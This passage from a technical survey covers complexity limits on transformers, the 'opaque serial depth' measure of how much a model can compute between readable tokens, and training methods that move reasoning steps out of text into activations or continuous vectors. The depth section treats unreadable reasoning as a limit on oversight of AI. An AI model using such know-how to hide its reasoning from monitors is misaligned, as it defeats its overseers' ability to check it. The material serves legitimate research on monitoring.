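Most of the negative results assume that TC0 and NC1 are different, which mathematicians are far from proving. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, from June 2026, calls it "a central open problem" to show that some explicit function needs TC0 circuits of more than polynomial size. It also notes that strong limits are unknown even for threshold circuits three levels deep.

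Recent progress has been on circuits with two levels. Chen, Tal and Wang proved in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (2026) that a certain function needs nearly n<sup>2.5</sup> gates. The best earlier lower bound was below n². Nag proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (August 2026) that another function needs nearly n³ connections between gates. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require proving that a problem in NC1 needs more gates than any power of n, at every constant depth.

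As of October 2026, it was still a conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) had to assume that TC0 does not contain NL. A proof of the conjecture would have made this assumption unnecessary, because NL includes all of NC1.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a different separation, VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the most important result of the year so far in its field. It shows that no polynomial-size circuits that add and multiply numbers can compute the permanent, a sum of products over all the ways of choosing one entry from each row and column of a table. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that these circuits must produce the right formula for any numbers, whereas computation on bits can take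 more shortcuts. The proof therefore doesn't change what is known about whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

Even if the conjectures are true, the theorems apply only to inputs beyond some unspecified length. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in 2022 that their bounds don't rule out a transformer solving hard problems when n is small. Greenblatt's test expressions have five to seven operations, which the pairwise method could handle in a few rounds, and a comment on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) notes that a "shallow" network can still have hundreds of layers. The theorems also concern only models that correctly answer every possible problem of a given length, so a model that gets 95% of the problems right doesn't contradict the theorems.

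An experiment by Gai and colleagues shows how hard it is to connect such theorems to a particular failure. They built a harness, an outside program that called a small transformer many times and tracked a search through possible solutions. They then trained a second model of the same size on records of these searches. On bracket sequences and small box-pushing puzzles, the second model never matched the harness, whatever training data they used. Their theorem offers an explanation, because if the conjecture holds, this kind of search can solve problems that a fixed-depth model can't. But larger models matched the harness and eventually outperformed it, although they too have a fixed depth and fall within TC0. On puzzles of a limited size, the smaller model may have been too small.

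A model may not be able to do everything its layers could in principle express. The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Results on rearrangements of five objects suggest that it sometimes does, while ordinary training can fail to learn multiplication even though the problem is shallow.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah quantified the depth of individual models as "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest chain of operations between one piece of readable text and the next. In an ordinary transformer, the prompt and every written token count as readable, so the chain can be no longer than one forward pass. A model that passes activations instead of words from step to step could have a much longer chain.

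Brown-Cohen and colleagues count steps, allowing only simple operations on one or two numbers. Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply a simple function. The second layer takes four steps, one to multiply, two to add four numbers in pairs, and one to apply the function again. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add, which brings the total to nine.

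Strictly, the measure is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-weight model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-weight model. They count operations far smaller than steps of school arithmetic, mostly the multiplications and sums inside each layer, so a bound of 4,490 doesn't mean that a model can add 4,490 numbers one after another.

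Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a more specific standard for what counts as readable text. This fairly permissive standard still counts a model's written reasoning as readable after the usual further training, even if that training has made it hard to follow. The version on the website of their organisation, Redwood Research, gives the approximate depth of a standard transformer as the number of layers times (4 × log₂ of the width + log₂ of the text length + 17). A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, reading 131,072 tokens, would have a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. No open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000. The measure can mislead, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose depth is high mainly because of sequential operations that do very little computing. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a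 flaw in their definition.

Researchers disagree about whether such a bound is reassuring. Fabien Roger suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without putting the information into words. Roger counts about 400 sequential operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, presumably treating a whole matrix multiplication as one operation, so a model could run 250 such passes in a row without producing text and still meet this criterion.

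Geoffrey Irving put this kind of argument to experts in circuit complexity. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his account of their shared view that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The pairwise method helps explain why. It can combine about a million steps in twenty rounds, so a limit of several hundred layers excludes very little at the lengths people use in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite problems, such as planning a long series of actions, that theorists believe circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve. But for a 1,000-token prompt, the logarithm of the length is about 10, and their bounds for Gemma 3 are in the thousands.

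Sheffield and colleagues use the measure more modestly, to compare designs before training. They recommend that companies report it alongside direct tests of what a model can do without written steps.

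## Training models to drop the written steps, 2023–2026

Nye and colleagues found in 2021 that the benefit of a scratchpad disappeared when retraining removed all the steps at once. From 2023, researchers tried to move the steps into a model's layers more gradually, a process they call internalisation. The models still learn from written solutions, but when tested they give only the answer. By 2024, a small model trained this way could multiply two nine-digit numbers.

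### Predicting a teacher's activations

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, described written reasoning as horizontal, because it moves from token to token, and wanted to make it vertical, moving from layer to layer. They first trained a teacher model to solve problems with written steps. They then trained a student model to answer from some of the teacher's activations instead of its text. Because the teacher would be unavailable at test time, they trained a third model, the emulator, to predict those activations from the question alone.

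The teacher's activations form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each written token. Deng and colleagues took one vector per layer along the diagonal, so the first layer's vector came from the start of the steps and the top layer's from the end. Each layer of the emulator therefore had to account for a little more of the solution than the layer below. With GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers, this gave 100% accuracy on four-digit multiplication during development, compared with 29.9% when every vector came from the first written token.

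Finally, the researchers joined the emulator to the student and trained the two together on answers alone, which allowed them to depart from the teacher's method. This raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 9.4% to 21.9%. After this stage, the researchers could no longer translate the predicted activations into words that resembled the teacher's steps.

Word problems also have more than one correct solution. To add 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator trained to match both predicts the average of two sets of activations, which corresponds to neither. Letting it choose among several predictions raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2%.

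GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, got 96% of five-digit multiplication problems right, compared with 2% after ordinary training on questions and answers. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, got only 10%. Deng and colleagues suggested that a model might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations, but 12 layers soon proved enough for this task with a simpler training method.

### Deleting the steps from the front

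Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, did without the teacher and the emulator. Their method, stepwise internalisation, trains a single model:

1. Train the model to write the full steps and then the answer.
2. Delete a few tokens from the front of the steps in every training example, and continue training on what remains.
3. Repeat the deletion until the examples contain only questions and answers.

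For 12 × 34, the full steps are 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. The model reads and writes every number with the units digit first, so the steps appear as 84 + 063 and the answer as 804. The first stage of training deletes the 8, so the model has to start from "4 + 063". Later stages delete the rest of the 48, then the 360, until the model has to produce 804 immediately. Each stage requires the model to do only a little more of the calculation without writing it down, and the model still trains on any steps that remain.

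After the first s step tokens are deleted, training minimises −log P(z<sub>s+1</sub>, …, z<sub>m</sub>, y | x), where x is the question, z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>m</sub> are the tokens of the steps and y is the answer. When s reaches m, the objective becomes −log P(y | x), the same as in ordinary training on answers, but the model starts this last stage with weights that already do most of the calculation.

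In the multiplication runs, Deng and colleagues deleted eight more tokens of the written steps in each pass through the training data. The steps for a nine-digit product take 246 tokens, so removing them all takes about 31 passes. Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which can make accuracy collapse. After every deletion, they therefore reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that tracks earlier adjustments. About 2% of the time, they also deleted more tokens than the schedule required, to prepare the model for the next stage.

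When they left out either measure, or deleted from the end of the steps, a model learning seven-digit multiplication lost its accuracy and never fully recovered. Deleting sixteen tokens per pass failed too. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed.

The table gives GPT-2 Small's percentage of correct products when both numbers have the length shown.

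| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Emulator and student (2023) | 97 | 10 | – | – |
| Stepwise internalisation | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Written steps kept | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When multiplying nine-digit numbers, the internalised model was about 11 times as fast as the one that wrote its steps. It still runs a forward pass for each digit of the answer, but it never writes a partial product. On eleven-digit numbers, the model could not internalise all the steps. It still wrote some of them, and got over 70% of the products right at four times the speed of a model that wrote every step.

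Training on answers alone can produce better results than those in the table if the examples vary in difficulty. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned products of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer numbers. They present their own method as more general because it can in principle be applied to any kind of written steps.

Results on GSM8K were more modest. Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, solved 51% of the problems after stepwise internalisation, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% with written steps. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion weights, improved only from 28% to 31%, and scored 74% with written steps. GPT-4 scored 44% when Deng and colleagues prompted it to answer immediately.

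### Why the middle digits are hard

Multiplying 47 by 36 in columns shows what a model has to learn through ordinary training. The units column contains 7 × 6 = 42. The tens column contains 4 × 6 = 24 and 7 × 3 = 21, which add up to 45. The hundreds column contains 4 × 3 = 12. The 42 leaves a 2 in the units column and carries 4 to the tens, making 49. The 49 leaves a 9 in the tens column and carries 4 to the hundreds, making 16, so the answer is 1,692.

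The final 2 depends on one pair of input digits. The 9 depends on three pairs, two in its own column and one through the carry. In longer numbers, the middle columns contain the most products, and they also depend on all the columns to their right through carries. When both numbers have four digits, the answer's fourth digit from the right depends on 10 pairs and its fifth on 13. The first digit formally depends on all 16, but a rough estimate of the product is usually enough to determine it.

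Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, summarise each column in a single running total. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them a<sub>i</sub> in the first number and b<sub>j</sub> in the second. The total for column k is

t<sub>k</sub> = (sum of all a<sub>i</sub> × b<sub>j</sub> with i + j = k) + ⌊t<sub>k−1</sub> / 10⌋

where the last term is the carry, rounded down. The answer's digit is the last digit of t<sub>k</sub>. For 47 × 36 the totals are 42, 49, 16 and 1. A model that has the right total at each position knows both the digit to write and the amount to carry.

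Researchers trained two models of the same design, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, on four-digit multiplication. The model trained by stepwise internalisation got every test product right. Training on answers alone produced the failure that the University of Chicago described, with about 1% of products right even at twelve layers. The two-layer model's success confirms that the failure was not caused by too few layers, which multiplication's membership in TC0 had already suggested.

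The answer-only model quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between, and its errors on them stopped falling even though training kept adjusting the weights to reduce them. Bai and colleagues concluded that the model had settled into a local optimum, a set of weights that small changes do not improve. When they replaced single input digits at random, the model's middle digits were unaffected by changes to some of the input digits that determine them.

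In the successful model, each first-layer attention head usually attends to one pair of input digits and stores a combination of them at the current position. The second layer retrieves the stored pairs needed for the next digit of the answer. For example, at the position of the second number's hundreds digit, one head combines the two tens digits, and another combines the first number's units digit with the second number's hundreds digit. Both pairs belong to the hundreds column, and the second layer retrieves them from that position when the model produces the hundreds digit of the answer.

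Simple probes recovered the running totals much more accurately from the successful model than from the failed one. In a three-dimensional view of the successful model's activations, the ten digits lay at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The failed model's activations showed no obvious pattern.

Bai and colleagues then got ordinary training to work by adding a second target. They trained the model so that, as it produced each digit, a simple formula applied to the output of two second-layer attention heads would give the running total. For 47 × 36, those targets would be 42, 49, 16 and 1. With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy on four-digit products without seeing written steps. The targets still supply the intermediate results in another form, much like the extra training targets that helped Li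 and colleagues' models with addition modulo 7. They also apply only to multiplication, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty instead to writing numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 weights can do the multiplication. This is a good argument for choosing a suitable layout, but a language model receives its numbers as a line of text, so it would still have to learn to build the grid.

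### Learning without intermediate results

In *Seq-VCR* (2024), Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues introduced a method of the same name that gives the model no running totals or written steps. They noticed that activations in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small became less varied when it was trained on five-digit multiplication. They suspected that this "representation collapse" left the model unable to store carries and partial results.

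Seq-VCR adds two penalties to the usual training objective. One penalizes components of the activations that vary too little across problems, with a standard deviation below 1. The other penalizes pairs of components that rise and fall together, since the second adds little information. Arefin and colleagues also placed two pause tokens, a kind of filler token, between the question and the answer.

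| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 25% | 0% |
| Pause tokens | 28% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR | 52% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR and pause tokens | 99.2% | 99.5% |

Neither penalty contains any information about multiplication, so the 99.5% accuracy is strong evidence that a model can learn to multiply without being shown intermediate results. It is less certain why the method works. Seq-VCR alone made the activations more varied but left five-digit accuracy at zero, so collapse can't be the only obstacle. The pause tokens presumably allow more parallel computation, but using four, six or eight instead of two did not consistently help. As in Bai and colleagues' experiments, the unsuccessful models failed on the middle digits.

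Arefin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to evaluate arithmetic expressions. Seq-VCR brought the models' accuracy close to that of models that wrote out their steps, though the latter remained more accurate on the longer expressions. Adding layers improved accuracy with every method.

### A proof for one problem

The first proof that training can internalise steps concerns parity. Given n bits, the model must say whether an odd number of the bits in a secret subset of size k are 1. Changing any one of those k bits reverses the answer, so a model that has found only some of them does no better than chance, and training on answers gives it almost no information about how to improve. Earlier work had proved that standard training methods fail on this problem with any reasonable number of examples.

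Written steps break the problem into pairs. With 16 secret bits, the steps give the parity of eight pairs of bits, then of four pairs of those results, then of two pairs, and finally of the last pair, which is the answer. Each of these 15 values depends on only two others, so each is easy to learn.

Stepwise internalisation that removes one value at a time needs k − 1 stages, or 15 in this case. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, remove a whole level at once. Their schedule, Log-ICoT, starts with all the steps, then blanks out the eight lowest values, then the next four, then the next two. This takes four stages, or log<sub>2</sub> k in general. At each stage, one more layer takes over one more level of the calculation.

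They proved that a transformer with log<sub>2</sub> k layers learns parity on this schedule with very high probability when n is large. Each stage needs slightly more than n² examples, up to a constant factor, and a single update of the weights. After training, the model answers in one forward pass, and its error shrinks rapidly as n grows.

The proof depends on a heavily simplified transformer. Training changes only the attention weights, and a fixed function replaces the small network in each layer. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, this function turns the average of two bits into their product, which is their parity. Fixed gates determine which positions each layer can write to, and a mask stops the layer from reading values on the same level or above. Training also rounds the weights to whole numbers after every update so that later stages don't disturb earlier layers. Blank tokens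 replace the deleted steps, so the model keeps a position for every intermediate value.

These choices build the shape of the calculation into the model, so the model only has to learn which values to combine. In an experiment with 30 input bits, 16 of them secret, a four-layer model of this kind reached 100% accuracy. Huang and colleagues note that applying Log-ICoT to a language model would require a way to divide its solutions into stages, because most written solutions don't have such neat levels. Parity is also a problem that shallow circuits can solve. The theorem shows how training can find a calculation that fits in the layers, but it doesn't change the limits on what the layers can compute.

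### Vectors in place of words

Other methods keep the intermediate steps but stop turning them into text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in which the model feeds the activations from its last layer back into its first layer as the next input. Each of these vectors, called a continuous thought, gives the model another pass through its layers, as a written token would. Serial depth therefore grows with the number of vectors, whereas stepwise internalisation has to fit the work into the passes that produce the answer.

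Coconut borrows the idea of removing written steps gradually during training. The model first learns to write full solutions. Then, in stages, two vectors replace the first step, four replace the first two, and six replace the first three. A last stage removes any remaining written steps. On GSM8K, GPT-2 scored 34.1% with six vectors, compared with 16.5% after training on answers alone and 42.9% with written steps.

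The gradual schedule accounts for a good part of that gain. A model that skipped the earlier stages and used vectors from the start scored 14.4%. A model that went through the stages but received no vectors scored 21.6%, and one that received pause tokens instead scored 24.1%. Stepwise internalisation, which removes text in smaller pieces and uses no vectors, had already reached 30.0%, so the vectors may add only a few points to a well-designed schedule.

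In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) thought that Coconut fell short because the model forgot what it had learned in earlier stages of training. CODI trains without stages. The same model learns to solve each problem both with written steps and with six vectors instead. An extra training target pushes the vector version's activations towards those of the written version, in every layer, at the colon in "The answer is:". With written steps, the activations there already reflect the whole solution. Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the written solutions because the model could otherwise have copied the answer from it.

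With CODI, GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% with written steps. Meta's 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 scored 55.6% with CODI and 61.6% with written steps. Later methods use different training signals. *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises each vector separately, which makes training more stable. In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) match broad statistical patterns in the activations of the versions with and without written steps. They reported accuracy approaching that of written steps, but noted that implicit methods still often fall short of it.

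### Reading calculations in the vectors

Because a vector isn't readable as text, researchers can compare it with the model's vocabulary to see which tokens it would most likely have produced. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, did this for Coconut and CODI. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to find her total time. In Coconut's vectors they found 30, then 40, then 70, which match 10 × 3, 5 × 8 and their sum.

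The researchers built a forward-chaining search to work when nobody knows the correct solution in advance. It starts from the numbers in the question and moves through the vectors in order. For each vector, the search takes the most likely whole number as the result of a step, then lists the calculations that could have produced it. The inputs may come from the question, earlier results or the previous vector.

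The next stage tests each candidate step by changing the question. Suppose the candidate is 10 × 3 = 30, where 3 is the number of crosswords Carmen solved. Changing that number to 6 should make the same vector decode to 60. The search makes three such changes for each candidate. It then works backwards from the final answer, linking the steps that passed the test into a complete chain.

For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found a verified chain for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of its three tests, 84% when each had to pass two, and 67% when each had to pass all three. Verified chains were much rarer for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points, so failing to find one is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. For Coconut on Llama 3.2, the share of verified chains was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2.

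These figures come from 460 GSM8K problems chosen to suit the method. In each problem, every number is different and fits in one token. Both models had also been trained on written calculations, which may be why their vectors are readable. The tests show that a vector changes as the proposed step predicts, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses that step to reach its answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that the vectors often do less than expected. Hao and colleagues had reported that Coconut explores several paths at once on logic puzzles, where it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written steps. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed the vectors, the model nearly always gave the same answers to these puzzles. They then trained models to answer in three ways, immediately, with vectors, or with written steps, using the same data for all three. On the logic puzzles,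 vectors gave almost no advantage over an immediate answer. On GSM8K the advantage was at most 5.9 points, and in two of the four models the immediate answers were slightly better.

### Transfer to other problems

Most of these successes concern a single task. Deng and colleagues trained a separate model for each number length and tested it on multiplying numbers of that length. Bai and colleagues studied only the multiplication of four-digit numbers. These results therefore do not establish that a model that can multiply nine-digit numbers internally can also divide them, or evaluate an expression with several multiplications.

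There is more evidence for word problems. Shen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on problems in the style of GSM8K and tested it on three other collections. SVAMP contains simple problems with varied wording, GSM-Hard contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers, and MultiArith contains multi-step problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
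|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 30.9 | 44.1 | 7.1 | 70.9 |
| Stepwise internalisation | 19.0 | 40.9 | 4.4 | 39.0 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 61.1 | 12.8 | 96.1 |
| Written steps | 61.6 | 66.7 | 15.6 | 99.3 |

The skills the model learned with CODI carried over to new sets of school math problems, but the model failed on GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers. The model that wrote out its steps also failed there, so the failure is not specific to internal reasoning.

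Stepwise internalisation did worse than training on answers alone in every column, although it had helped Mistral 7B in Deng and colleagues' experiments. The method needs careful tuning, and Shen and colleagues may not have found the best settings for Llama.

The form of the written steps used in training also affects the score. The usual training solutions for GSM8K contain only equations. When Shen and colleagues used solutions written in full sentences instead, GPT-2's score fell from 30.1% to 3.2% with stepwise internalisation and from 43.7% to 35.3% with CODI.

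## Chaining facts stored in the weights, 2024–2026

In the multiplication experiments, the prompt supplied both numbers, so the models only had to learn a procedure. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model also has to retrieve facts from its weights, first that his wife is Michelle and then that Michelle was born in 1964. Earlier studies had found that language models often stored both facts in such a pair but failed to combine them, and that larger models had the same problem. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small transformer could learn to combine stored facts in one forward pass, but usually only after training for far longer than it needed to memorise them.

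### Invented facts

Wang and colleagues invented their facts, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. They trained an eight-layer transformer of the GPT-2 design from scratch on atomic facts, which were single statements about an entity, and inferred facts, which followed from two atomic facts by a rule that was not included in the data.

For the composition task, they created 2,000 entities and linked each to 20 others through different relations, which gave 40,000 atomic facts. An inferred fact chained two of these links. Each question named a starting entity and two relations, and the model had to give the entity at the end of the chain. The entity in the middle, like Michelle in the example, is called the bridge.

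The comparison task had 1,000 entities with 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute took one of 20 values. Here an atomic fact was an entity's value for one attribute. For age, an inferred fact was whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another.

In both tasks, the researchers isolated a small share of the atomic facts, 5% for composition and 10% for comparison. The model learned the isolated facts individually but never saw them used in an inferred fact. The easier test used new combinations of facts that the model had seen in other combinations. The harder test used combinations of the isolated facts, which the model could get right only if it applied the rule to all the facts it knew.

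### Training long past memorisation

In the main composition run, the training data contained 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic fact outside the isolated group. After about 14,000 updates, the model got more than 99% of the training facts right but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations. The researchers kept training on the same data, and after roughly 50 times as many updates, the score approached 100%. Dziri and colleagues had hoped to see this kind of delayed improvement, called grokking, in multiplication, but did not.

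The model generalised earlier when the training data had a higher ratio of inferred to atomic facts. With 18 inferred facts per atomic fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished memorising the training data. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data by changing the number of entities, but kept the ratio fixed, the gap between memorising and generalising stayed about the same. Earlier explanations of grokking had stressed the total amount of data.

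They explain this by how much each solution has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a model that memorises everything stores 40,000 atomic facts and about 274,000 inferred ones. A model that looks up one fact and then another needs only the atomic facts, plus a second copy of those that serve as the second hop, so it stores at most 80,000. Training includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that stores less. Raising the ratio increases the storage needed for memorising and hardly affects the two-step method, whereas adding entities increases the storage for both in proportion. In line with this account, stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

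### Why comparison carried over to isolated facts

The model learned to compare isolated facts but still had not learned to chain them after 2 million updates.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues read the model's activations as words from its vocabulary. They also swapped single activations for ones from a slightly different question to see which swaps changed the answer. In the composition task, the first five layers looked up the first fact and stored the bridge at the position of the first relation. The last three layers combined the bridge with the second relation and looked up the second fact. The bridge was readable in layer 5 even before grokking, but the answer barely depended on it. That dependence grew during grokking, so the late jump came from learning the second hop.

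The second hop happens in the upper layers, so any fact used there must have a separate copy in those layers. Training encourages the model to store that copy only if the fact appears as the second hop in some inferred fact, and the isolated facts never do. In a comparison, neither value depends on the other, so the model looks up both at the same time in its lower layers and uses its upper layers only to compare them. One copy of each fact is enough, and the isolated facts are stored in the same lower layers as the rest.

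Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the composition task and also paired facts from the two groups. The model eventually learned to combine an isolated fact with a familiar one that came second, but accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact was isolated, whatever the first fact was.

Zhang and colleagues also examined how the upper layers handle a single fact. The model has already found the answer by layer 5, and a simple linear formula predicts almost perfectly what the upper layers do with it. They only convert the answer into output, so learning an isolated fact does not train them to look it up. The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplying the facts as activations instead of words. This substantially improved performance on the combinations that had failed, as did a looped design that runs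 the same layers twice.

### A search through 28,000 facts

Wang and colleagues also made a harder version of the comparison task, which has become the strongest evidence for reasoning in the weights. They removed the isolated facts from training, so the model could learn about the entities in those facts only from comparisons with entities whose values it knew.

Suppose the question is whether Xan is younger than Yara, and no statement gives either age. The data includes statements that Xan is younger than Ana, Ana is 5, Ben is 9, and Ben is younger than Yara, so Xan must be younger than Yara. Finding Ana and Ben is the difficult part, because each person in a question appears in more than 50 statements on average, and each useful intermediary in more than 900.

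The training data contained 563,000 facts, or about 28,000 for each attribute. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received facts about one attribute as text, in one test the full set and in another about 5,400 facts connected to the two people in the question. GPT-4-Turbo received only the smaller set because the full set did not fit. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model and source of facts | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
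|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, selected facts in the prompt | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all facts in the prompt | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, selected facts in the prompt | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Grokked transformer, facts in the weights | 99.3% | – |

Gemini scored below chance with written reasoning because it often concluded that the question could not be decided, which counted as wrong. It did so in 70.7% of its replies when the prompt contained all the facts. Most of the written reasoning that reached the right answer contained invented facts or logical errors.

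During training, the small transformer inferred most of the missing values, although the training objective did not directly require them. At test time, it could answer a question by looking up two ages and comparing them, without having to search.

The test was uneven, however. The other two models date from before models learned to reason at length, and longer reasoning might well correct their tendency to give up early. The small transformer was trained only on this task, with about 545,000 comparisons, while the other two first received the facts in the prompt. The small transformer could do nothing else, and it would have needed more training to learn about a new person.

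The search is also much easier for a computer program than for a reader. If a statement says that Xan is the same age as someone whose age is known, that gives Xan's age. Each missing age has about 54 comparisons. With 20 equally common ages, the chance that at least one comparison is a match is about 94%, and the others set upper and lower limits. A short program could fill in nearly all the missing ages this way, and a model that can write and run code could produce that program. The experiment still shows that training can work out the consequences of facts in advance and store them. Wang and colleagues describe memory in weights and memory in text as complementary, since weights lose detail and can produce false facts, while text stays exact and can serve as a reference.

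Wang and Sun, two of the same researchers, later tried a related test against reasoning models in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025). The test used networks of equations such as X = 5, Y = 3 and X + Y = Z. A model that learns these facts should be able to store Z = 8 and use it in the next equation, a process they call "parametric forward-chaining". Ordinary transformers can't do this because they learn facts in one direction only. After training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", a model typically can't name Mary Stone's husband. Similarly, a model that has worked out that 8 equals Z still has to reverse this fact before it can look up Z.

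Wang and Sun built a model that predicts its own internal representation of the next entity instead of the entity's name. A memory layer keeps the representations of similar names apart. In their problems, the unknown quantity was three hops from the known ones, among 400 to 6,500 facts. The model scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort and a Gemini reasoning model, both of which had the facts in the prompt. Its accuracy also fell less than theirs as the problems grew. Ordinary transformers failed at every size.

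So the advantage held against early reasoning models, although those are now well over a year old. But it required a design that, as Wang and Sun acknowledge, relied on the researchers' knowledge of the task, such as the fact that every name belongs to exactly one entity. A program can easily solve these equations too, by substituting known values until it reaches the unknown one.

### The data cost of each hop

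Wang and colleagues used only two-hop compositions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the task to three and four hops. They trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 500 invented people, each with a short profile listing relations to others. Each hop could use any of 20 relations, so each added hop multiplied the number of possible questions by 20.

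The table shows the number of training questions with which the model got at least 80% of new questions right. For three and four hops, this is the smallest number tested.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The 20,000 questions that were enough for two hops left the model below 10% on three and four hops. Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. Three points are weak evidence for exponential growth, and the amounts of data they tried were widely spaced. Growth was slower on a smaller dataset with 10 relations, where three hops needed 5 times as much data as two, and four hops needed 20 times as much as two.

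The number of combinations seems to matter more than the length of the chain. When the researchers greatly reduced the combinations by allowing only one possible relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples.

The order of training also made a large difference. Starting with two-hop questions, then adding three-hop and then four-hop ones, cut the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing all three kinds from the start helped only a little. As in stepwise internalisation, the model learned better when each stage added a little to what it could already do. Here it first formed the lookups for early hops in its lower layers, and later stages built on them.

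Swapping activations in the trained four-hop model showed that it did the lookups one after another. Changing the first bridge had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second had the most effect in layers 2 and 3, and later bridges had their effect in higher layers. In principle, the model could have used fewer rounds by merging relations in pairs, as in the chain of 16 instructions, but each merged relation would be a table with an entry for every person it might apply to.

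Yao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on depth for models whose attention doesn't depend on the person named in the question. For some sets of relations, k hops need at least k / (8pdH) layers, where p is the number of bits per activation, d the number of activations per token and H the number of attention heads per layer. The limit is very weak for models of realistic width. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the limit for four hops is a tiny fraction of one layer. The evidence that extra hops use up layers therefore comes from the experiments.

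### Natural facts and shortcuts

Language models learn most of their facts from ordinary text. Abramov and others (2025), cited by Pan and colleagues, found that such text often has too low a ratio of inferred to atomic facts to trigger grokking. Adding artificial inferred facts could raise the ratio enough.

Correct answers are also hard to interpret when models are trained on ordinary text. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year, a model may answer "the United States" only because the actress and the country often appear together, without recalling 1984. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. According to Pan and colleagues, removing such direct associations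 cut models' performance by nearly a factor of three.

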